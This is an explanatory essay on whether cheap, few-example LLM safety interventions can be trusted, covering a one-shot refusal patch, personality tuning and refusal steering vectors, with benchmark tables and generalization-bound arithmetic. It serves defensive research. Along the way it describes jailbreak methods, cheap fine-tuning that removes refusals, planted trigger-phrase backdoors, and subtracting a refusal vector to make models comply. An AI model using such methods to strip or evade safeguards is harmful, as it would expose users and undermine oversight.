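# How much evidence a cheaply tuned safety intervention needs before it can be trusted

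## Cheap safety interventions and the claims made for them

A safety intervention is a change to a language model, or to how it runs, meant to make the model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Such changes have usually needed a lot of data. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports that one strong defence used 4,947 harmful prompts with refusals and 165,297 harmless prompts. The paper's own method uses 66 short sentences. Other groups report large gains from a few hundred prompts, and one group from a single example.

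Building such an intervention takes minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), so anyone who runs a chat service on an open model could deploy one the same day. Deciding whether to rely on it is harder. The intervention is built from very few examples, called its tuning set, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from tests that researchers ran afterwards. Judging those tests requires knowing how models learn to refuse and how researchers measure refusal.

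### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text, adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This training rewards only plausible continuations, so at this stage the model will continue a request for bomb-making instructions about as readily as a request for a soup recipe.

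Further training turns a pretrained language model into a chat assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good answers and train the model to produce those answers. They also have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model towards the kind that people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this using a separate model that predicts the preferences, while direct preference optimization doesn't need one. The model learns to refuse during the same training, because some of the requests are harmful and the good answer to those is a refusal. It refuses because its weights make "I can't help with that" the most likely continuation of certain prompts, not because any code inspects the request.

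*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that current models refuse plainly worded harmful questions but still answer many of them when they are put inside a jailbreak, a prompt built to get past the refusal. A jailbreak may wrap the question in a story, write it in cipher, or add a string of odd characters that a computer search found to work.

Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. For a request x and a desired answer y, it lowers the loss −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y. The training program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the examples is an epoch.

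Updating billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so many people train a low-rank adapter instead. The original weights stay frozen. For a large weight matrix W, training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, so together they hold 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many as W.

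Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals as easily as it can add them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, cite earlier work that compromised one of OpenAI's GPT models by training it on ten harmful examples for five epochs, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The damage can also be unintentional. When they tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, only on database queries, the share of harmful test requests that it answered rose from 0 to 15.4%. This is a practical problem for the several companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, and one of the cheap interventions is a direct response to it.

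### From answers to an attack success rate

A benchmark is a fixed list of test items. For refusal the items are harmful requests: 330 of them in HEx-PHI, 520 in AdvBench, 100 in JailbreakBench. Another widely used benchmark, HarmBench, also comes with its own grader. A grader is the person or model that decides whether an answer is harmful, and in this literature it is nearly always a model. An evaluator sends every request to the model under test, passes each answer to the grader, and counts:

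attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ requests

HEx-PHI has 330 prompts, so each harmful answer adds 0.3 percentage points to the attack success rate, and 33 harmful answers bring it to 10%. The term "attack" is slightly misleading because it also covers plain requests that use no trickery.

Papers differ in what they count. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) leaves out answers that make no sense, so 12 harmful answers and 4 garbled ones among 100 requests would give 12/96, or 12.5%. Its grader is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that follows written rules. Under those rules, an opening such as "Sure, here is" does not by itself make an answer harmful, but a refusal that leaks specific technical methods counts as harmful. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) counts every answer that is not a refusal.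 Sheng and colleagues report the complement, a defence success rate, which is the share of jailbreak prompts that the model refuses.

An attack success rate is therefore specific to the list of requests and the grader used to measure it. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model wants the failure rate, which is the share of harmful requests, drawn from a stated source, that still get a harmful answer. That source might be everything the users of a particular service will type next year, which no benchmark samples from.

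### The one-shot patch

The one-shot patch is meant to restore refusals in a model that used to refuse harmful requests but stopped because of fine-tuning. The patch is further training on a single harmful request paired with a refusal.

To find the pair, Zhang and colleagues collected 256 harmful instructions in 11 categories, mostly from an older set of red-teaming prompts (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and had the undamaged Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal to each. They then used a selection algorithm to search for the candidate that, when trained on, would bring the damaged model's answers to harmful requests closer to the original model's without changing its answers on the customer's own task. The algorithm selected the request "How can I bypass system security checks?" with the answer "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." Some of the other candidates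 repaired the model less well.

Training on this pair runs for 10 epochs at a learning rate (the size of each step) of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With one example, each epoch is a single update, so the whole repair takes ten small steps and a minute or two of GPU time. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the "one-shot" repair of GPT-4.1 used ten.

For the main test, the researchers damaged each model by tuning it on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, applied the patch, and sent it the 330 HEx-PHI requests. They had checked that none of the 256 candidates overlapped with that benchmark. They scored the answers with HarmBench's grader. For GPT-4.1, they also report results after harmless tuning on database queries. The table gives attack success rates and the number of harmful answers out of 330 that each percentage implies.

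| Model | Tuning that did the damage | Original model | After the damage | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% (5) | 95.5% (315) | 0.0% (0) |
| Mistral 7B | 100 harmful examples | 23.6% (78) | 98.5% (325) | 16.4% (54) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1% (40) | 98.8% (326) | 10.0% (33) |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 harmful examples | 0.0% (0) | 96.4% (318) | 0.0% (0) |
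| GPT-4.1 | harmless database queries | 0.0% (0) | 12.4% (41) | 0.0% (0) |

A drop from 95.5% to zero is striking, but the results for the original models suggest a more modest claim than that the patch makes models safe. Each patched model ends up at about the level it had before it was damaged, or somewhat below. Llama and GPT-4.1 were originally at or near zero and return to zero. Mistral originally answered 78 of the 330 requests and still answers 54, or one in six, after the patch.

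According to the paper, a single example lets safety be "fully recovered". "Recovered" is accurate because all of these models already refused most harmful requests before the experiment began, though Mistral did so less reliably than the others. That one example can undo the damage seems to show that the damage left most of this ability in place. The paper's gradient analysis supports this interpretation, since one refusal pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as a large batch of refusals. These results don't show what one example would do for a model that had never learned to refuse.

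Within those limits, the result is robust. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of harmful examples to 500 and then to 1,000. They also tuned models to take on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and planted a trigger phrase that switched harmful answers on. In one variant, they added the patch's own security question to the damaging data, paired with a harmful answer. After the patch, Llama gave at most one harmful answer in 330 in any of these settings. Mistral's rate of harmful answers stayed between 15.5% and 22.8%, and Qwen's between 9.1% and 11.6%, always below their starting rates.

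The patch also preserved performance on the customer's task. Llama scored 98.3 on database queries and 84.9 on school mathematics problems both before and after the patch. On the Llama 2 model whose failure rate had risen to 15.4%, six of seven other repair methods left a rate between 2.1% and 14.6%. The seventh reached zero, as the patch did, but added 2.45 GPU-hours to tuning, compared with 0.02 for the patch.

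### Personality tuning on 66 statements

Personality tuning trains a model to give consistent answers to sentences from public-domain personality questionnaires. For example, the model should respond to "I insult people" with "I do not agree with this statement." The tuning set contains no harmful requests. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, and Merzouk and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, developed it further.

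Plain fine-tuning on 66 such pairs would presumably teach a model to fill in questionnaires and little else. The ingredient that matters is latent adversarial training. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token by a list of some thousands of numbers, the token's activation. Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model fail and then trains on them. Latent adversarial training skips the search for inputs and disturbs the activations directly. In symbols, with f(x) for the activations that a statement x produces, δ for the disturbance and θ for the weights, it solves

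min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(y | f(x) + δ) ]

The inner part finds the worst disturbance of size at most ε. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the model still outputs the right answer y under that disturbance.

Merzouk and colleagues do this on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. In each round, they take a batch of statements, each preceded by an instruction that sets up a personality self-assessment. They hold the weights fixed and use 16 search steps to find a disturbance that pushes the model towards agreeing with "I insult people". The disturbance acts on the input layer and on layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and its length is at most 6. With the disturbance in place, they then make four updates to a rank-64 adapter to bring the model back to disagreeing. They stop after 30 rounds, or 120 updates, because the model's general ability starts to fall after that.

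Two hypotheses might explain why training a model's personality would affect how it responds to requests for malware. Le and colleagues describe a model as a mixture of personas. In their view, a jailbreak draws out an unpleasant persona, and training that firmly establishes a conscientious, agreeable one makes this harder. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that the representations of personality and harm avoidance in the model's activations may share structure, so that stabilizing one stabilizes the other. The papers support these hypotheses with outcomes, but leave for future work the more direct test of comparing what the model learned with a refusal direction inside it.

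Refusal could have leaked into the training in one place, the final sentence of the questionnaire instruction, which allows the model to decline a question and supplies the words for doing so. Merzouk and colleagues retrained the model without that sentence and got an attack success rate of 4% on direct requests, which they considered within the normal variation between runs. So the sentence does not seem to explain the effect.

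The two papers share a name and both give the figure of 66 statements, but their tuning sets differ, so evidence for one recipe may not apply to the other. Le and colleagues use 45 positive statements, for the model to agree with, and 21 negative ones about malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Merzouk and colleagues' main version uses only negative statements, about carelessness, unkindness and emotional instability.

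Both teams test on HarmBench, with direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak. GCG and AutoPrompt use the target model's gradients to search for strings of tokens that make it comply with the request. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts from templates. In PAIR, a second model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's answers, and TAP does the same along several branches at once. The table shows attack success rates in percent, before and after personality tuning.

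| Model | Reported by | Direct | GCG | AutoDAN | AutoPrompt | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Le and colleagues | 17 → 5 | 27 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 18 → 0 | 25 → 3 | 26 → 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Le and colleagues | 3 → 3 | 40 → 34 | 7 → 6 | 17 → 12 | 15 → 11 | 21 → 20 |
| Mistral 7B | Merzouk and colleagues | 79 → 33 | 78 → 3 | 81 → 1 | 74 → 1 | 73 → 25 | 68 → 17 |

Merzouk and colleagues chose their settings on Qwen3-8B, where they report rates at or near zero for most of the attacks over eight runs. They applied the same settings to Mistral without adjustment and trained it for only eight rounds, so they regard its results as a lower bound on how well the method can work on that model.

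How well the method works depends heavily on the model. Averaged over the six columns, Llama 3 goes from 21% to 2%, while Llama 2 only goes from 17% to 14%, which is little protection. A more heavily tuned variant brings Llama 2 down to about 8% but makes it less helpful. The Llama 3 results are therefore a poor guide to Llama 2, even though the two are generations of the same company's models. All the models in both papers have between 7 and 8 billion parameters, so there is no evidence yet on large ones.

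The tuning set contains no harmful requests, so every harm benchmark, including HarmBench, tests the method on a kind of request it wasn't tuned on. Le and colleagues also tested six other collections of harmful requests, on Llama 3 only. The average share that the model handled wrongly fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. It fell from 9.9% to 4.4% on Do-Not-Answer, from 7.0% to 2.7% on HEx-PHI, from 3.3% to 1.0% on StrongREJECT, and from 3.0% to zero on JailbreakBench.

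This is the most relevant evidence in either paper because it comes closest to testing the intervention on requests from a different source. It is also modest, since the improvement on JailbreakBench is only three answers out of 100. The starting points are hard to compare across papers. Le and colleagues report that the unmodified Llama 3 fails on 7.0% of HEx-PHI, while Zhang and colleagues report 1.5% for the unmodified Llama 3.1. The models are closely related and the requests come from the same benchmark, so some of that gap may well come from how each team scored the answers.

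### A refusal steering vector

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations while the model runs. It involves no training and leaves the weights unchanged. The usual method for steering refusal comes from work by Andy Arditi and colleagues in 2024, and both Li and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues follow it.

They take 128 harmful prompts from four public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench among them, and 128 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They run each prompt through the model and record the activation at the end of the prompt, at every layer. For each layer ℓ the vector is the difference between the two averages:

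r(ℓ) = average activation over harmful prompts − average activation over harmless prompts

Averaging cancels out details specific to single prompts, and subtracting removes what the two sets have in common. If activations had only two numbers, and the harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1), the vector would be (2, 0). The second number is 0 because it is the same in both averages.

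A model has dozens of layers, so this yields dozens of candidate vectors, and more if one also tries different token positions near the end of the prompt. Li and colleagues rank the candidates by how strongly each controls refusal on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts. A candidate qualifies only if it can make the model refuse harmless requests when added and comes from the first four fifths of the layers. Cheng and colleagues chose layer 15 for Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 for Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 for Qwen 3 8B, each with a different token position. In total, the method uses 256 prompts to compute the vector and 64 to choose it. Cheng and colleagues call 128 training prompts per set "standard".

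To use the vector, one adds it to the activations at the chosen layer, at every token of the prompt and of the answer as it appears:

h′ = h + α · r

Here h is the activation and α, a positive number, is the strength. In a model with refusal training, the activations of harmful prompts lead the later layers to produce a refusal. Adding r moves the activations of any prompt towards those of harmful prompts, so the later layers tend to produce a refusal. This could defend against jailbreaks, which succeed when a harmful prompt fails to trigger a refusal by itself. But adding r to every prompt's activations also makes the model refuse many harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

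The strength of the push has to be set separately for each model. Too little changes nothing, and too much spoils ordinary answers. Sheng and colleagues, whose refined version of the method scales the push according to the prompt, settled on 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.45 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.14 for Gemma 2 9B.

Such a vector may capture more than refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses them, and the subtraction keeps both differences. *ALTSTEER* (2026) avoids this by contrasting harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. Sheng and colleagues build their vector in the same way.

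They also report the most impressive defence figures for plain addition, which they tested as a comparison for their refined method by adding their refusal vector to every prompt. They applied seven kinds of jailbreak to each of 100 AdvBench questions. Adding the vector raised Llama 3.1's average refusal rate on these prompts from 48% to 100%, and its rate on the prompts in cipher from 0% to 100%. The average rose from 21% to 100% for Qwen 2.5 and from 25% to 99% for Gemma 2.

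This experiment is limited evidence about the 256-prompt recipe for two reasons. First, the researchers built the vector from 720 harmful prompts, which they sorted by the model's response, so both the amount of data and the contrast differed from the recipe's. Second, 420 of those prompts came from AdvBench, which was also the source of the test questions. The tuning data did not include the jailbreak methods used in the test, and the team removed close duplicates of the test questions, but the underlying questions were still similar in kind to those used for tuning.

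Li and colleagues provide less direct evidence for the vector computed from two sets of 128 prompts. They steered six models with vectors for traits such as openness or flattery, then measured how each vector changed the attack success rate and how closely it aligned with the refusal direction. Under a jailbreak that dictates the first sentence of the answer, vectors closer to the refusal direction reduced harmful answers more in five of the six models, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed no such relation (0.15). A direction computed from 256 prompts therefore seems to capture something that governs refusal well beyond those prompts, at least in models above a certain size. How far adding that direction as a defence lowers the failure rate has to be measured separately.

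### Requests nobody has tried

Once one of these models is released to the public, users will send it requests that differ from those in HEx-PHI. They will write in other languages, spread a request over several messages, upload documents, and try jailbreaks newer than the benchmark. Even if they sent only requests of the same kind, a model that passed the whole test could still give harmful answers. Suppose the patched Llama gives a harmful answer to one such request in a thousand. If the 330 test requests are independent draws from the same source, it has about a 72% chance (0.999 to the power 330) of giving no harmful answers on the test. At the same failure rate, a service that receives 100,000 such requests would give around a hundred harmful answers.

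There is no particular reason to doubt the reported zeros, but they cover only the requests that were tested. Whether to rely on an intervention depends on how well these results predict its performance on requests nobody has tried.

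## What the tuning examples alone can prove

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a model's error rate on new examples, calculated from its record on old ones and holding with a stated confidence. If the tuning set alone gave a tight bound, a safety intervention would need little further testing. But with 66 examples the bounds are very loose and, more seriously, they only cover new examples of the same kind as the old ones.

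### Counting the models that tuning could have produced

A model's error rate here is the share of new examples, from the same source as the tuning set, that it gets wrong. In personality tuning, agreeing with "I insult people" would be an error. Suppose tuning picks one model from a finite list H of candidates that someone could have written before seeing the data, and the chosen model makes no errors on n independent examples.

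Take a candidate whose true error rate is above ε. It gets one example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all n right with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The list holds at most |H| such bad candidates, so the chance that any of them gets a perfect score by luck is at most |H| · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

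error rate ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. If nobody used the 66 examples to choose the model, the list has one entry, so ln|H| is zero and the bound is 3.0/66, or 4.5%. If tuning chose among about a million (2^20) candidates, ln|H| is 13.9 and the bound rises to 26%.

Choice is easiest to measure in bits. Twenty yes-or-no decisions can lead to 2^20 different models, which is 20 bits. Each bit adds 0.69 to the fraction's numerator. With 66 examples, the bound reaches 100% at about 91 bits and becomes uninformative.

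| Choice made using the examples | Bound with 66 examples and no errors | Examples needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None (model fixed beforehand) | 4.5% | 300 |
| 20 bits | 26% | 1,686 |
| 91 bits | 100% | about 6,600 |
| 8.4 million bits | none | about 580 million |

The last row is for a rank-64 adapter on a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. The adapter has 524,288 numbers, stored at the usual 16 bits each, so the 91 bits are enough to store only five of them. An adapter normally covers many matrices, which makes the gap between the 91 bits and the adapter's full size even larger.

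The formula is slightly pessimistic because it replaces (1 − ε)^n with something larger. Without that step, the bound is 22.5% at 20 bits and 63% at 91 bits, both still too high to justify relying on a model.

Splitting the data can greatly reduce the number of options to choose from. The refusal-vector recipe builds its list of candidate vectors before it uses the 32 harmful validation prompts. With 25 layers and four token positions, the list would have 100 entries, so picking one would take less than seven bits. If the chosen vector made the model refuse all 32 prompts, the bound on its failure rate would be (4.6 + 3.0)/32, or 24%, even though the vector consists of thousands of numbers.

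### Why large models can still have useful bounds

Counting treats all candidates alike, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for any model with millions of adjustable numbers. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") lets the candidates have different weights. Before seeing the data, one chooses a prior, which gives each candidate h a weight P(h) so that the weights sum to 1. The term ln(1/P(h)) then replaces ln|H|. The bound is tight if the prior gave a lot of weight to the model that tuning found. In its general form, the theory covers a probability distribution over models and measures how far the data moved that distribution from the prior.

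A compression bound uses a prior in which each extra bit needed to describe a model roughly halves its weight. A model that a compressor can squeeze into a short file therefore gets a tight bound. The frozen base model adds nothing to the length, provided that the examples played no part in its training, so only the change made by tuning has to be described. This is how a model with eight billion weights can have an informative bound. If the model makes some errors on its n examples, the usual form is

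error rate on new examples ≤ error rate on the n examples + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) derived the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, meaning bounds that beat random guessing. It treated each document in a web corpus of over nine billion tokens as one example, and it trained models in an extremely compressed form to obtain the bounds. Those models wrote ungrammatical text, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024). The second paper treated each token, rather than each document, as an example. Using a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, it obtained bounds for a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, compressed only by rounding the weights. These bounds cover fresh draws of the next token in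 contexts that occurred in training, but they don't cover new contexts.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, have since removed the need to compress, at least for image classifiers. They divide the space of inputs into regions and work from how the data fall among them. With 1.2 million training images, they get a bound of 30% for one large network with a measured error rate of 20%. With 66 examples, their computable formula gives a bound above 100% at 95% confidence, however one draws the regions.

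The recent result closest to refusal training is by Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They adapt guard models, which label a request and its answer as safe or unsafe. Their smallest adapter for a 32-layer model has one trainable number per layer, rounded to two bits, plus a 16-bit scale that all layers share, for a total of 80 bits. Adapters of this type gave informative bounds with as few as 792 examples.

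Standard low-rank adapters gave only vacuous bounds, even with ranks of just 1 to 4 and about 300,000 examples, because describing them took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. On the same examples, the tiny adapters lowered the bound from 100% to between 17% and 23%, but their measured error rate was 2 to 7 points higher than the standard adapters'.

An 80-bit adapter counts as 91 bits in the formula once the encoding includes its own length. If the adapter made no errors on 792 examples, the upper bound on its error rate would be 8.4%, compared with 65% if it made no errors on 66 examples.

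Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a rank-64 adapter, the same rank as in personality tuning, on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics and programming. They then trained a much smaller adapter to imitate it. The small adapter was on average 14,796 times more compressible. The bound applies only to the small adapter, and it holds however freely the large one searched. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy, but a bound this tight required between 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts. One could presumably compress a personality-tuned adapter in the same way, but with 66 examples the bound would still be far too loose to use.

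The same arithmetic applies to interventions that change only the system prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the space of possible prompts is so large that an uninformative prior can make bounds vacuous on small samples. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each freely chosen token takes 16.6 bits, so five tokens nearly use up the 91 bits. A prior that already favours the right sort of prompt would help.

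### Limiting what tuning can learn from the data

Another way to keep the description short is to restrict the tuning. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) uses a search that never computes a gradient. At each step, the algorithm makes a random change to the model, compares the result with the best version so far on the whole data set, and records only which one did better. If the random seed is fixed in advance, b comparisons can lead to at most 2^b different models, no matter how many weights each step changes.

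For any one model, the probability that its error rate on s independent examples differs from its true error rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2sε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray. Multiplying by 2^b, requiring the result to be at most δ, and solving for b gives the number of comparisons one can afford:

b ≤ (ln δ + 2sε²) / ln 2 − 1

For 66 examples, a gap of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is (−3.00 + 1.32)/0.69 − 1, or about −3.4. This is negative, so the guarantee fails even for a model fixed beforehand. It takes 185 examples to guarantee a gap of at most ten points for such a model, and 878 to allow 20 comparisons. With 66 examples, the guaranteed maximum gap is about 17 points for a model fixed beforehand and about 36 points with 20 comparisons.

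This formula is stricter than the first because it also covers models that make errors on their examples, and a perfect record is stronger evidence than a mixed one. Under both formulas, each further bit of choice requires more examples.

Labiad and colleagues tested the method on 7,473 school mathematics problems, for which they allow 100 to 150 comparisons. The formula gives a gap of 7 to 8.5 points for that range. In one experiment, 150 comparisons raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on separate test problems from 80.0% to 82.9%, so a model can learn something useful under this restriction. Personality tuning makes a similar number of updates, 120, but each update follows a gradient and moves the whole adapter, so each can draw far more than one bit from the data.

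### New examples of the same kind

Even if a better method gave a bound of 1% from the 66 personality statements, it would only limit how often the model responds wrongly to further statements from the same source. The bound wouldn't cover requests for malware, because nothing in these formulas connects such requests to the personality statements. Collecting 6,600 statements instead of 66 wouldn't change that.

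It is also hard to identify the population the examples came from. The researchers selected the statements from questionnaires in which several items measure the same trait, so the statements are neither a random sample nor independent. The one-shot patch is an even clearer case, because an algorithm searched for the example that worked best. Even if that example had been drawn at random, handling it correctly would only put an upper bound of 95% on the model's failure rate.

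The 128 prompts used to compute a refusal vector are at least harmful requests, drawn from four collections. A bound based on them would apply to other prompts from those collections, but not to the same prompts inside a jailbreak.

Lamb and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover changes to the prompts, the system prompt or the model that writes the answers. Zhu and colleagues note that their bounds fail when the domain changes, unless one has labelled examples from the new domain. If the model was chosen without using those examples, the description length drops out of the formula and the calculation becomes an ordinary test on separate data.

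That last point helps lightly tuned interventions. A personality-tuned model counts as fixed beforehand for any harmful requests that nobody used to build it or choose its settings. If someone had used 330 independent harmful requests to choose among the 256 candidate examples for the one-shot patch, the choice would have involved only eight bits, and a patch with no failures on those requests would have a bound of (5.5 + 3.0)/330, or 2.6%. All of that evidence would come from the 330 requests rather than the single tuning example.

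### When the example only selects a behaviour

An upper bound of 95% is hard to reconcile with the zeros that the one-shot patch achieved on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1. The patch probably reached zero because it only had to restore refusals that these models had already learned.

The best argument for tiny tuning sets is that selecting a behaviour the model already has may take very few examples, while learning one from nothing takes many. In PAC-Bayes terms, this is a claim about the prior. If a small update could only move the model between four existing behaviours, tuning would be a two-bit choice, and 66 examples without an error would bound the error rate at 6.6%. But nobody knows how to list those behaviours in advance, and even a perfect prior would only lower the bound to 4.5%. Evidence that the selected behaviour works on new requests has to come from outside the tuning set.

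Zhang and colleagues support the idea by analyzing gradients. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into directions ordered by strength. For refusal examples, the 20 strongest directions account for 86% of the gradient's energy (the sum of the squared strengths) in Llama 2 and 92% to 95% in Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen.

They then compared the directions from a single refusal with those from the average gradient over their safety examples. On their scale, 0 means the two sets share nothing and 1 means the smaller set lies entirely within the larger. Three refusals of general requests scored between 0.75 and 0.94 across the four models. Finally, they edited damaged models along only the strongest directions of the refusal gradient, and twenty directions were enough to restore the models to their level of safety before the damage.

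These results fit the explanation well, but some of the numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The gradient of a weight matrix for one text is a sum of rank-one terms, one per token, so any short text gives a gradient with few directions, whatever its subject. The overlap score also depends on how many directions are kept. If the batch gradient spans R of 4,096 dimensions, a random set of directions would score R/4,096 on average. A score of 0.85 is therefore far above chance if R is 100, but about equal to chance if R is 3,500. The "20 dimensions" appear to be counted per weight matrix, and a model has hundreds of matrices, so the edit is much larger than 20 numbers.

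The choice of example matters too. The overlap scores cover only three general refusals, which also repaired Llama 2 best, leaving attack success rates of 0% to 0.3%. Refusals from specific categories were less effective. After training on 100 harmful examples had raised the rate to 95.2%, a refusal about illegal activity reduced it to 0.6%, one about hate and violence to 12.4%, and one about malware to 16.4%. These large improvements support the idea of a shared direction. But the malware example left 54 harmful answers out of 330 where a general one left none, so the refusals do not all push the model in the same way.

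The researchers also found that the repair converged within ten epochs for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of steps depends on how many directions the loss curves along, not on the number of weights. The theorem concerns how fast the training loss falls and gives no upper bound on the failure rate for new requests.

The evidence suggests that if a model refused reliably before fine-tuning damaged it, one well-chosen refusal can repair it about as well as a large batch, so a small tuning set is not in itself a reason to distrust the repair. But requests that got past the original model will probably often get past the repaired one too.

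The conclusion is harder to extend to personality tuning, which aims to make a model safer than it originally was. The selection argument may still hold, because the models that personality tuning improved already refused some requests. Supporting that argument would require a similar comparison between the gradient from the personality statements and the gradient from a batch of refusals.

### One switch or several

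A small intervention may be able to switch on refusal, but the model could have separate mechanisms for refusing different kinds of request. If so, an intervention built from a narrow set of examples might activate only the mechanism for the kind of request in those examples.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate refusal directions for 11 categories, some about safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, and others about requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Each direction came from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions were clearly different. The cosine similarity between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

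Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The researchers tested on 100 prompts that called for a refusal and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unmodified model handled half of each group wrongly. At the strength they report for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts that called for a refusal and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal, for example whether it cited safety or said that it didn't understand.

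Removing a single category's direction turned between 0% and 73.5% of the refusals of harmful prompts into other answers, depending on the category and the model. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories did so for 69.5% to 87.1%. This suggests that the categories share a large component that no single category's direction fully captures.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested sets of one, two, three and five directions on Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough to produce or suppress them, and adding more helped little. Several different directions worked about equally well. For refusals that came from an instruction to refuse everything, even five directions did not give reliable control. The tests used 50 prompts per setting, so small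 differences would not have shown up.

For an intervention that adds refusals, both studies support the selection argument. A few dozen to a few hundred prompts are enough to find a direction that makes a model refuse, and it doesn't have to be the only correct one. But pushing the model harder towards refusal doesn't make it better at recognizing a harmful request inside a jailbreak. In the tests by Joad and colleagues, Gemma handled 50% of the prompts correctly before steering and between 49% and 51.5% afterwards.

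## Repeating the tuning and keeping selection out of the test

Published results for an intervention tuned on little data usually come from one tuning set. Repeating the same procedure with other examples may give a different failure rate, because a set of one example, or even 66, can easily be unrepresentative. The reported size of the tuning set can also understate how much data went into the intervention, since a researcher can search through hundreds of candidates and settings and still truthfully report a tuning set of one.

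### How much depends on the examples

Zhang and colleagues made 14 patched versions of the damaged Llama 2, each tuned on a single refusal. Their attack success rates ranged from 0 to 16.4%, with a median of 3.3% (11 harmful answers out of 330), and four exceeded 10%. All 14 were tested on the same requests, so an unlucky choice of test questions can't explain the spread. But the study used only one example per category and reported one figure per example, so it isn't clear how much of the variation comes from the category, the wording or the training run.

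The results vary much less when the search algorithm picks the example. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on three other data sets, and again with refusals written by four different models. The seven winning examples left Llama 2 with a rate of 0 to 0.6%, Llama 3.1 with 0 to 0.9%, Qwen with 9.8% to 11.7% and Mistral with 14.1% to 19.6%. One of them paired the request "Tell me something bad" with the answer "I don't understand what you're asking for," which is hardly a refusal. The procedure, including the search, seems fairly repeatable. Someone who skips the search and writes their own example should expect results closer to the range of the 14.

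For steering vectors, the data set that the prompts come from matters more than which prompts are drawn from it. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) computed refusal vectors from seven safety data sets, using 128 prompts with refusals and 128 with helpful answers for each vector. They tested the vectors on Llama 3.1 8B and on Tülu 3 8B, an open model with public fine-tuning data. They measured steerability, the share of prompts on which a vector can change the model's response at one or more of the strengths they tried. They averaged this share over two tasks, making the model answer harmful prompts by subtracting the vector and making it refuse harmless ones by adding it.

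| Source of the 256 examples | Steerability, Tülu 3 8B | Steerability, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven different data sets | 0.730 to 0.990 | 0.667 to 0.960 |
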